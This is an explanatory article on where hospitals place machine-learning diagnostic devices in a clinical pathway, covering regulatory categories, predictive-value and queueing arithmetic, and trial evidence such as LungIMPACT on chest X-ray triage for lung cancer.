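# Where an algorithm's output enters a diagnostic pathway: how hospitals place machine-learning devices, who acts on them, and what goes wrong

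## What is a hospital placing, and where in the pathway can it go?

A machine-learning device is software that regulators treat as a medical device and that produces its output with a model the manufacturer trained on data, such as a large archive of past X-rays. Hospitals use these devices to look for disease in scans, endoscopy video, photographs of the retina or skin, heart tracings, and the readings of patients who may be developing sepsis. Radiology accounted for more than 75% of the roughly 1,000 algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026). The journalist Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reported at least 255 radiology clearances in 2025.

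A hospital that buys a device must also decide where its output will enter the clinical pathway, meaning the ordered steps, people and time limits that take a patient from first suspicion to diagnosis and treatment. The point of entry is the step at which the output first reaches a person or changes what happens. Software for detecting lung nodules could move an X-ray up the queue, draw a box round a shadow while the radiologist is reading the image, check the radiologist's report afterwards, or send out a result on an image that no radiologist has opened. The software could be identical in all four cases, but the number of cancers found and the number of healthy people sent for further tests would differ a good deal.

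### One chest X-ray, from request to treatment

Suppose a woman in England goes to her general practitioner (GP) with a cough that will not clear. The GP thinks lung cancer unlikely but wants to exclude it, and requests a chest X-ray. Because X-rays use ionising radiation, the law in Great Britain assigns responsibility for each step. *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, which the government last updated in September 2024, describes the roles. The GP is the referrer and must follow the hospital's referral criteria. The hospital, as the employer, writes the procedures and decides who may do what, and it cannot delegate those duties. A practitioner, who must be a registered health professional, is responsible for justifying the exposure, which means judging that it is worth the radiation. An operator carries out the practical part, in this case the radiographer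 who positions the patient and takes the X-ray.

The picture then goes into the hospital's image archive and joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a report. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in imaging) or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer with further training in interpretation) opens it and writes the report. The employer must make sure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of every exposure, as the British Institute of Radiology points out in *Advice sheet 3 non medical referrers to imaging*. Under the regulations, that evaluation is also an operator's duty, so whoever does it needs suitable training and a written entitlement.

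The report returns to the GP. If it raises a suspicion of cancer, the patient has a CT scan, a specialist team takes over, a biopsy usually settles the diagnosis, and treatment starts. The time from the end of the examination to its report is called the turnaround time. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to adopt, examined software for these X-rays. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, a clinical expert told the committee that in some areas lung cancer specialists refuse a CT referral until the X-ray has a report. A reporting backlog therefore delays the CT scan and every step after it.

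Not every X-ray follows that order. In an emergency department or a minor injuries unit, the person who requested the image may look at it and act before the formal report is written. If a device sends its output to everyone with access to the image, a nurse practitioner at the bedside would then see it first and a radiologist some hours later. The output would enter the pathway at a different point from the one the radiology department had in mind.

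Imaging departments also do much besides reading images. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into nine stages: ordering, approval and billing, scheduling, preparation of the examination, image acquisition, worklist assignment and prioritisation, interpretation, reporting, and follow-up. Researchers have built software for all nine but have concentrated on interpretation and reporting. The diagnostic devices that hospitals argue about mostly enter at worklist assignment and prioritisation, interpretation, or reporting.

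### What comes out of the device, and what its intended purpose allows

The simplest output is a flag, a yes-or-no alert attached to an examination. A mark is a box, outline or coloured patch on the part of the image that looks abnormal. Some devices score how suspicious an examination or a single lesion is, say from 0 to 100. Others assign the examination or lesion to a category such as "normal" or "nodule". Measurement tools return a length or a volume. The newest output is a draft report in ordinary prose. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes an early system that wrote clinically acceptable drafts of chest X-ray reports, but only under constrained conditions.

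A device may also reject an image as too poor to analyse and return no result. NICE's committee noted that none of the studies it considered reported how often this happened. It was concerned about people with scoliosis or severe obesity, in whom a good X-ray is hard to get. A hospital needs a plan for rejected images as well as for flags and scores.

How a hospital may use each of these outputs depends on the device's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and patients for which the manufacturer has had it cleared or certified. The United States distinguishes these uses most explicitly. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls they need, and most image-reading software is in the middle one, class II. To market a class II device, a manufacturer usually submits a "510(k)" notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Within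 class II, the FDA has separate device types for triage, detection and diagnosis, and a fourth for detection and diagnosis combined.

The FDA's category for triage software began with a single product, Viz.ai's ContaCT. Viz.ai applied in 2017, the FDA granted the application in February 2018, and the agency wrote the device type into regulation two years later. Under the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), such a device notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. It does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and every patient still receives the standard of care in parallel. The FDA product code for the type adds that the device provides no information from its image analysis other than the notification.

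Detection software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers such devices for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. It excludes devices intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review, triage patients or recommend a diagnosis. Diagnosis software characterises how suspicious for cancer an already found lesion is. Under the current US rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user makes the diagnostic and management decisions. Combined detection and diagnosis software finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings. The FDA moved it down from the strictest device class in June 2025, according to Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*. A classification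 for machine-learning software that makes measurements appeared in June 2026 in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

These types of device differ in what the manufacturer had to prove. For detection and diagnosis software, the FDA wants test results in which readers perform better with the device than without it. For triage software, it wants evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time until a clinician reviews the urgent images. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that a triage flag makes a radiologist more accurate. If the doctors on a ward start to treat the flag as a second opinion, they are relying on evidence that the manufacturer never had to collect, and the FDA lists this misuse among the risks of triage software. The agency kept the distinction in April 2026,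 when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt all four types from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports that the agency refused because evaluating a device that finds lesions takes different methods from evaluating one that scores a lesion the user has picked out.

The label of a detection or diagnosis device must also describe the intended reading protocol, meaning whether the clinician looks at the image before, with or after the output. A hospital can therefore look up at which of these points the manufacturer tested the device.

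None of the four US types removes the clinician from the pathway, and none of the 14 products that NICE assessed had approval for autonomous diagnosis. In Britain, the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* treats interpretation software as optional equipment that may support clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* likewise reserves responsibility for the evaluation to trained people. NICE's committee was slightly less strict, requiring software to work alongside clinician reporting unless it has approval for autonomous diagnosis. On the government's reading of the regulations, that approval would not be enough for an X-ray. However, the government's guidance does not bind a court, and the regulations do not cover MRI, ultrasound or retinal photographs,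 which involve no ionising radiation.

### Threshold, sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A device that flags cases nearly always gives each case a score and calls it positive if the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the device calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the device catches more disease and raises more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. A sensitivity figure in a brochure holds for one threshold, and means little without the specificity at that threshold.

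Neither figure answers the question that a clinician faces when a flag appears, which is how likely this patient is to be ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. It depends on the device and also on how common the disease is among the people examined:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

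Suppose a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom are ill. It flags 900 of the 1,000 ill patients and 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 50%. If only 1% of the patients are ill, the same device flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 8.3% (90 of 1,080 flags) because there are fewer ill patients to detect and more healthy ones to flag wrongly.

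This is the main difficulty for the woman with the cough. GPs mostly request chest X-rays to rule out cancer in people who probably do not have it, whereas patients on wards and in emergency departments are more often ill and may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. A device that looks accurate on emergency patients may therefore do worse on GP referrals. Its flags may be right less often because cancer is rarer, and its sensitivity may fall because the cancers are smaller. NICE found eleven studies that compared readings with and without software, or software against specialists, but only one involved patients referred by GPs. Its committee declined to apply the accuracy figures to GP referrals and recommended that the NHS use the software only in research.

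Lower specificity sends more healthy people for CT scans, causing anxiety and expense. If sensitivity is lower, more cancers are missed and found later, when treatment is less effective.

Negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct, can mislead in the opposite direction from positive predictive value. NICE's committee thought the software's most promising use was ruling out normal X-rays with high confidence, and one study it considered reported a negative predictive value of 0.97 for the software alone and 0.94 for clinicians alone. That comparison is fair for the patients in that study, but where 1% of patients are ill, a program that called every X-ray normal would score 0.99. When few patients are ill, a high negative predictive value is therefore almost no evidence that a program can detect illness unless its sensitivity is also reported.

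### Five positions

A hospital can place the output in five main positions, which differ in how much unaided human reading they leave.

Triage leaves the most to the clinician, who still reads every case but in an order set by the device. It can only help by saving time, and moving one patient up the list makes others wait longer, so the FDA counts delay to other patients among its risks. The order can also affect the reading, because a radiologist who finds an X-ray at the top of the list knows why it is there. NICE's committee worried that a clinician may be less likely to notice an abnormality in an image sorted as "probably normal".

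In second reading, the clinician makes a first assessment alone, before seeing the device's output or before someone compares the two. In one design, software compares the radiologist's finished report with what the device found in the image and raises an alert only when they disagree. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* takes that example from a field study with 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. Where two people already read every case, as in much breast screening, a device in this position can also replace one of them, which removes one of the human readings.

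In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the algorithm's output during the first assessment. This does not reduce the number of readings, because the clinician still reads every case. But the clinician no longer looks at the case unaided first.

Under rule-out, cases that the device scores as very low risk get fewer human readers, or none. Hospitals begin to save labour on a large scale with this placement, because most examinations in most populations are normal. But if the device misses something in a case that no one opens, nobody is in a position to notice.

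In autonomous reading, people act on the device's result without any clinician reading the case. Rule-out with no human reader is in effect autonomous reading, but only for the cases the device labels normal.

Other lists divide the range into more steps. Anwar Padhani and Nickolas Papanikolaou, two prostate imaging specialists, set out six ways of adding a device to the ordinary reading of a prostate MRI, from decision support to standalone use, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?*. They place triage nearer the autonomous end than the order above does, because a "low suspicion" label can delay a cancer diagnosis or make a reader more likely to miss the cancer, even though a person eventually looks at the scan. This is a reasonable objection to ranking placements by the number of human readings alone. They also argue that a device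 needs to be more accurate as oversight falls, with "near-perfect accuracy" for autonomous workflows. They recommend against standalone use, but concede that it may have a place where radiologists are very scarce.

### How Rajpurkar and Topol group them

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed a coarser division in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* in July 2025. They object to concurrent use because readers who see the output sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount it when it is right, as Rajpurkar told Radiology Today, and because the assisted reader often does worse than one would expect from how the reader and the algorithm perform separately. They suggest that the two should no longer do the same task on the same case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises the three arrangements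 they propose instead.

In the AI-first model, the device works first and the radiologist interprets afterwards. The two authors' main example is software that assembles the clinical background from the patient's electronic record. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts and the device complements that work, for example by turning detailed findings into a short, structured conclusion with follow-up recommendations. In the case allocation model, the hospital divides the cases so that the device handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and both handle the rest. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, reports that the two authors favour case allocation and see three ways to do it: ruling out normal cases, assigning readers by risk, and assigning cases by their complexity as it emerges.

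The five positions match this scheme only roughly. Rule-out is case allocation, and so is autonomous reading when it covers part of the caseload. Triage fits best under AI first. Second reading follows the same order as the doctor-first model, although the scheme's examples of that model are about writing up rather than checking. The scheme deliberately gives concurrent reading no category of its own.

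A hospital can use more than one arrangement. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre where the device reads chest X-rays first overnight, but the doctor reads them first when residents are learning. Rajpurkar says departments should ask "Which model when?" instead of "Which model?"

The editorial presents its framework as an argument. It calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and it concedes that the AI-first model needs software much better at handling clinical context than what exists. Its premise is also open to challenge, because showing a clinician the output sometimes helps. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites an international prostate MRI study in which readers improved on both sensitivity and specificity when they used the device. The editorial does establish that "AI-assisted" can refer to several quite different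 jobs, and that a hospital has to say which one it means.

### The same device in different positions

An example with 10,000 patients, 100 of them ill, shows how much the choice matters. A clinician working alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the device has 90% for both. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so knowing that one missed a case doesn't help predict whether the other did.

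The clinician alone finds 80 of the 100 ill patients and raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 healthy ones, or 495. If a patient counts as positive when either the clinician or the device flags them, an ill patient is missed only when both miss, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the pair finds 98. A healthy patient avoids a false alarm only when both correctly call the case negative, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the pair raises false alarms on the other 14.5%, or about 1,436 patients. If a patient counts as positive only when both flag them, the pair finds 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the ill and raises false alarms on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the healthy, or about 50.

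Each rule corresponds to a position in the pathway. A second reading in which any disagreement leads to further tests follows the "either positive" rule. Rule-out with no human reader follows the "both positive" rule, because the clinician never sees the cases that the device classifies as negative. A patient is therefore positive only if the device, and then the clinician, classifies the case as positive.

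| Arrangement | Ill patients found, of 100 | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Cases the clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone, or with triage | 80 | 495 | 14% | 10,000 |
| Second reading, either positive | 98 | about 1,436 | 6% | 10,000 |
| Rule-out, both positive | 72 | about 50 | 59% | 1,080 |
| Autonomous reading | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0 |

No placement in the table is best overall. The second reading finds 18 more ill patients than the clinician alone, but it also sends about 940 more healthy people for tests. Rule-out removes almost nine-tenths of the reading and nearly all the false alarms, but it misses eight ill patients whom the clinician would have found. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease and on the next test.

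Changing the threshold can make this trade-off less severe. Suppose the hospital lowers it for rule-out until the device has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. The device then passes 99 ill and 4,950 healthy patients to the clinician, who finds about 79 of the ill and raises about 248 false alarms. The clinician reads half the cases and, per 10,000 patients, misses less than one more ill patient than when working alone. At that setting the device would be unsuitable as a stand-alone reader, because it would raise a false alarm for half of all healthy patients.

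In breast screening, a device can save human readings or find more cancers, depending on where it is placed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation on more than 280,000 stored examinations in which the device replaced the second human reader whenever it agreed with the first. Screening performance held up, and the number of second human readings fell by up to 87%. In a separate live service, a device checked cases only after two people had agreed that nothing was wrong, and passed the suspicious ones to an arbitrator. This saved no readings but found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The two results are not directly comparable, since the first comes from stored images and the second from practice. Having an arbitrator settle disagreements can spare a hospital some of the false alarms that the "either positive" rule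 alone would bring.

In practice the errors are almost never independent, because some cases are hard for both the clinician and the device, such as a small nodule behind the heart, a blurred image or a very early cancer. Suppose 80 of the 100 ill patients are easy cases and 20 are hard. The clinician finds 76 of the easy cases and 4 of the hard ones, and the device finds 78 and 12. Their overall sensitivities are still 80% and 90%. But even if their errors are independent within each group, they now miss six or seven of the same patients instead of two, and "either positive" finds about 93 instead of 98.

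In the extreme case, the clinician misses everything the device misses, and the device repeats all of the clinician's false alarms. The second reader then adds nothing, because "either positive" yields 90 ill patients and 990 false alarms, the same as the device alone, and "both positive" yields 80 and 495, the same as the clinician alone. In practice, the misses overlap only in part, because human misses often come from tiredness or a lapse in visual search, while a device's misses often come from images unlike those in its training data. The overlap is likely to be larger if the manufacturer used radiologists' reports as the correct answers in training, because the model then learned from cases in which the radiologists had missed the disease.

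The other reason is that people respond to what they see. The calculation treats the clinician's 80% and 95% as fixed, but they are fixed only while the clinician can't see the output. Concurrent reading has no row in the table because its result depends on how often the reader follows the device. A reader who always followed it would reproduce the device's 90 and 990, and one who always ignored it would stay at 80 and 495. Most readers fall somewhere in between. Automation bias (following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or missing what the system failed to flag) is strongest when the reader is unsure. For example, a radiologist might suspect a nodule, notice that the device has marked nothing, and decide not to report it. The hospital may have installed the device as a safety net, under the "either positive" rule, but for that patient it worked as "both positive".

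## Does moving flagged cases to the front of the queue get patients diagnosed sooner?

According to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, many institutions still read examinations in order of arrival, and the referring doctor's urgency label is often incomplete or ambiguous. An X-ray that shows a tumour may therefore wait behind forty normal ones. A triage device that moves it to the front will get it read earlier, but whether the patient is also diagnosed earlier depends on how long the queue was and what happens after the report.

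### The waiting-time model

In queueing theory, a sorted worklist is a queue with two priority classes. The radiologist opens an unflagged case only when no flagged case is waiting, and within each class takes the case that has waited longest.

Suppose that one radiologist works through the list and that a reading takes s minutes on average. Cases arrive at random, and both the gaps between arrivals and the reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which short values are common and long ones rare. Let ρ be the load, meaning the arrival rate multiplied by the mean reading time. It is also the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. Without sorting, the mean wait before the radiologist opens a case is

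unsorted wait = ρs / (1 − ρ)

Now let f be the share of cases that the device flags. A newly flagged case may have to wait while the radiologist finishes another case, which adds ρs minutes on average. It also waits for the flagged cases already on the list, and these add ρf times the mean flagged wait. Solving for that wait gives

flagged wait = ρs / (1 − ρf)

An unflagged case waits for everything ahead of it, and also for every flagged case that arrives in the meantime. Its mean wait is

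unflagged wait = flagged wait / (1 − ρ)

In this example, a list receives 10 cases an hour and each takes 5 minutes, so the load is 0.83. If 10% of patients are ill and the device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 18% of cases, and half of those flags are correct. The table compares this list with a quieter one that receives 6 cases an hour.

| Mean wait, in minutes | 10 cases an hour | 6 cases an hour |
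|---|---|---|
| Every case, unsorted | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Flagged cases, sorted | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Unflagged cases, sorted | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| Ill patients, sorted | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Healthy patients, sorted | 27.0 | 5.2 |

On the busy list, ill patients wait an average of 7.4 minutes instead of 25. The nine in ten that the device flags wait 4.9 minutes, while the one in ten it misses wait 29.4, longer than they would without the device. The average over all patients stays at 25 minutes because reordering the list doesn't add reading capacity. On the quiet list, ill patients wait only about 2 minutes less, because the queue was already short.

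The formulas also show how false alarms reduce the benefit:

ill patients' wait / unsorted wait = (1 − ρ × sensitivity) / (1 − ρf)

Ill patients wait less only if the device flags them more often than it flags patients in general. If it flagged everyone, the queue would stay in its original order. If specificity on the busy list drops to 50%, the device flags 54% of cases, and ill patients wait 11.4 minutes instead of 7.4.

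Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) built a fuller version of this model at the FDA in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. Their radiologist interrupts the current case when a flagged one arrives, rather than finishing it first as in the example above, because many triage devices are designed on that assumption. The model also allows for a second radiologist, emergency cases that take priority over flagged ones, and different reading times for ill and healthy patients. They checked its equations against simulations. In one scenario, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per case at a load of 0.8, 10% of patients are ill, and the device has 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Ill patients wait 40 minutes without the device and about 36 minutes less with it. With a nearly identical device and a load of 0.3, the saving is only about 2 minutes. The saving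 is also smaller with two radiologists than with one. Triage therefore helps most at hospitals with many cases waiting and few radiologists to read them.

Thompson and colleagues convert the minutes saved into outcomes for stroke, using an earlier estimate that for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment begins, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability. This works only if each minute saved in the reading queue brings treatment forward by a minute. That may be nearly true when a stroke team is waiting for the scan. It is less likely for the woman with the cough, whose GP has sent her for a chest X-ray, because she faces several more queues after the report.

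### The LungIMPACT trial

The LungIMPACT trial tested triage on this group of patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) reports the results. The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 in five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. The analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested for 86,945 adults. One trust, Leicester, contributed more than half of the X-rays.

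The investigators randomised days instead of patients. At each site, prioritisation was "on" or "off" each weekday, in equal proportions, so that differences in staffing would even out. The device, qXR from Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray in both groups. On "on" days it also sent an alert to the worklist for each X-ray it suspected was abnormal, so that someone could report it immediately. On "off" days, X-rays kept their place in the queue. In both groups, the person writing the report could see the device's marks. The trial therefore isolates the effect of queue position and can't show whether using the device is better than not using it.

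Prioritisation did speed up reporting. The median time from X-ray to report was 34.1 hours on "on" days and 47.0 hours on "off" days. None of the later steps improved:

| Median time from the X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
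| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ either. The time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because Woznitza and colleagues counted every later CT scan, including scans done months afterwards for unrelated reasons. They did this in case a normal result from the device had falsely reassured somebody. Including those scans could have hidden a real effect, so the 14-day figure is more useful, and it shows no difference.

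The trial leaves little room for a benefit in time to CT, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer. The interval for time to diagnosis is much wider, from 17% shorter to 16% longer, because only 558 patients had lung cancer, so a gain of a few days is still possible. The trial could not have detected the 13-hour gain itself, which is only about 1% of a 46-day wait. The investigators had planned it to detect a gain of 10 days. They expected earlier reports to lead to earlier steps later in the pathway, such as a CT scan before the patient went home, but this did not happen.

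The 13 hours may be an overestimate too. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from "on" and "off" days must often have waited on the same list. A flagged X-ray from an "on" day could then be read before older ones from an "off" day, which would make the "off"-day reports slower than they would have been without triage.

The device marked an abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people with cancer, so most of them could have benefited on an "on" day. But the radiologist or radiographer reported 53 of those 503 X-rays as normal, and the median time to diagnosis for these patients was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the device and the report both found an abnormality. Moving an X-ray up the queue doesn't help the patient if the reader then dismisses the finding. The investigators had not planned this comparison in advance, though, and some of the 53 cancers may have been barely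 visible.

The trial's interim results had looked better. According to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, principal investigator Nick Woznitza told a meeting that prioritisation had significantly shortened the time to CT, from 32 days to 27, in 2,750 studies. The difference disappeared in the full analysis of 13,347 scans.

### What happened after the report

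Under England's national lung cancer pathway, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In LungIMPACT, 88 patients had a same-day CT with prioritisation and 84 without it, while 241 and 236 respectively had one within 72 hours. Woznitza and colleagues give national medians for April 2025 of 2 days to report an X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days to wait for a chest CT. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*.

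In the queueing model, a head start can disappear in this way because sorting the X-ray list doesn't create any CT appointments. If the scanner is booked for two weeks, a referral that arrives half a day earlier gains half a day at most. It may gain nothing, because clinics and specialist meetings take place on fixed days. A patient whose report is ready on Tuesday morning instead of Tuesday evening still waits for Thursday's meeting.

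An earlier trial by some of the same investigators had given them reason to expect more. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes that trial, radioX, which involved no machine-learning device. Between June 2017 and August 2018, GPs referred patients for 8,682 chest X-rays at Homerton University Hospital in London. The investigators randomly allocated half-day sessions to immediate reporting, in which a radiographer wrote the report before the patient left the department, or to standard reporting within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

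In radioX, standard reports took a median of one hour, so immediate reporting saved about an hour at most. Patients with immediate reports were nevertheless diagnosed 31 days sooner. In LungIMPACT, reporting 13 hours sooner made no measurable difference to the time to diagnosis.

The most likely explanation is the difference in how the hospitals arranged CT scans. In radioX, the radiographer could request the scan directly, without going back to the GP, and the hospital offered every patient in the immediate group a same-day scan if the X-ray looked suspicious. The patient was still in the building, so nobody had to arrange another visit. Fifteen of the 49 people with lung cancer had their CT on the day of the X-ray. In LungIMPACT, hospitals could review an X-ray immediately and arrange a same-day CT in either group, but the protocol did not require it. The ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest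 X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the trial's public registration, told patients only that they might have a CT the same day "if possible".

However, radioX is limited evidence for so large an effect, and the true benefit could be much less than a month. It took place in one hospital, Homerton, and included only 49 cancers, 27 in one group and 22 in the other. Waiting times in the two groups overlapped a good deal, with the middle half of patients waiting 19 to 70 days with immediate reporting and 29 to 78 days without. The investigators had planned to measure time to treatment but changed to time to diagnosis because its date was easier to define. A nearby hospital with standard reporting also had a median of 63 days, which gives the comparison some support, but it diagnosed only 11 cancers that year. Homerton also had more delay to remove than the LungIMPACT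 trusts, where the median was 46 days even without prioritisation.

Two before-and-after comparisons cited by the LungIMPACT investigators provide weak evidence that these devices shorten waits. In a Scottish service with 68 lung cancers, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after the hospital introduced a chest X-ray device. At one English trust, the time from X-ray to chest CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. Both services reorganised the pathway at the same time, and the Scottish one also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through it. Woznitza and colleagues therefore argue that neither improvement can be attributed to the device. A prospective randomised study in Glasgow is testing prioritisation with qXR again. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that the hope in Scotland is to use the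 software to get patients a CT within 72 hours.

The LungIMPACT team proposes redesigning the pathway so that an abnormal flag prompts an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, follow-up appointments are booked before the patient leaves. This would copy the part of radioX that probably mattered, but it would take a lot of work. Among the X-rays on which the device and the report disagreed about some finding, experts reviewed 19,215 that the device had marked for an opacity, a vague term for any abnormal white area. They judged 11,284 of those marks to be wrong, equivalent to a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial. If every opacity mark triggered an immediate review, at least one patient in five would have to wait in the department for it, although fewer than one in a hundred of all patients has lung cancer. The result depends more on who does that review, and how quickly, than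 on the sorting.

### Reordering the list, or only sending an alert

Most other studies of triage measure turnaround time and don't follow what happens after the report. Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises that review as finding that systems that reordered the reading list reduced turnaround time by 43.7%, while systems that only sent a notification reduced it by 7.6%.

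The direction of that result makes sense because a notification has no effect until somebody notices it, stops what they are doing and opens the case. A radiologist who has seen many false alarms may ignore it. With a reordered list, the flagged case is already the next one to open. The exact percentages are less reliable, since hospitals that reorder may also have had longer queues, where the model predicts larger savings. LungIMPACT's reduction from 47.0 to 34.1 hours is 27%, which falls between the two percentages. A hospital buying a triage device should find out whether it reorders the list or sends notifications, because "prioritisation" can mean either.

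Results from individual studies vary as much as the model predicts. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* describes a simulation in which sorting shortened the mean turnaround of abnormal X-rays by 8% to 29%, depending on the set of images. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites a study by Kao and colleagues in which turnaround for abnormal X-rays fell by 44%, even though the software had a sensitivity of only 79% and a specificity of 70%. The same review cites Davis and colleagues, who found that report turnaround fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. Getting the report 8 minutes sooner can't directly account for a stay that was 46 minutes shorter. Either the earlier report set off something else, as in radioX, or the hospital changed in other ways during the study.

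A study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore reports a much larger effect, but it changed both the order of the X-rays and the way radiologists wrote their reports. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without a device. At least four weeks later, the same radiologists reported the same X-rays from a list sorted into four levels of urgency, using a tool that turned the device's findings into a structured report for them to edit. The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Mean turnaround, measured from the start of the reporting session, fell from 876 minutes to 82.

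Sorting can't explain most of that fall. In the queueing model, sorting makes unflagged patients wait longer, but in Singapore the turnaround for normal X-rays fell by 89%, almost as much as the 94% for critical ones. Much of the fall must have come from the assisted reports, which made every case quicker. They don't account for all of it, because average report-writing time fell by a factor of about four and turnaround by a factor of more than ten. The first session took place on the live worklist and the second on a saved set, so interruptions may have lengthened turnaround in the first. Any effect of sorting would show up within the second session, where average turnaround was 42 minutes for critical X-rays and 88 for normal ones, though only 28 X-rays were critical. That session also used images from patients whom the hospital had already dealt with, so it could not have brought anyone's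 diagnosis forward.

### Strokes, haemorrhages and clots

The case for triage is stronger in emergencies, where treatment can begin within minutes of the image. The clearest example is large vessel occlusion, a stroke in which a clot blocks one of the main arteries to the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot with a catheter inserted into an artery, usually in the groin, but brain tissue dies during any delay. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a cohort in which a device shortened the time from the CT scan of the arteries to notification of the stroke team by 22 minutes. The time from arrival at the hospital to puncture of the artery fell by 23 minutes.

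Nearly all of the time gained by the alert seems to have translated into earlier treatment, the opposite of what happened in LungIMPACT. The alert went to the team that would treat the patient, and that team had no other long queue to work through first. But the comparison was with standard care in one cohort, and hospitals often reorganise their stroke service when they install such software. Time to puncture is also a process measure, so a shorter time makes a better recovery plausible but does not demonstrate it.

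The same review cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. Hospitals normally read emergency head scans in much less than 512 minutes, which suggests that many of these scans were on a routine list and that nobody suspected a bleed. The pattern is similar for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Sridharan and colleagues cite work by Topff and colleagues in which an automated worklist shortened the time to diagnosis of incidental emboli, which are found on scans done for some other reason.

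A device can improve the order of a list most when the finding is unexpected. A doctor who suspects a stroke or a bleed has usually marked the request urgent already, so the scan goes to the front with or without software. A routine cancer scan that shows a silent clot has not been marked urgent. For a hospital that already reads every emergency scan within half an hour, the model predicts a gain of minutes at best, and a study there could easily find no difference. A large time saving at a hospital with an overnight backlog is therefore a poor guide to what a well-staffed stroke centre would gain.

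### The NHS plan for chest X-rays

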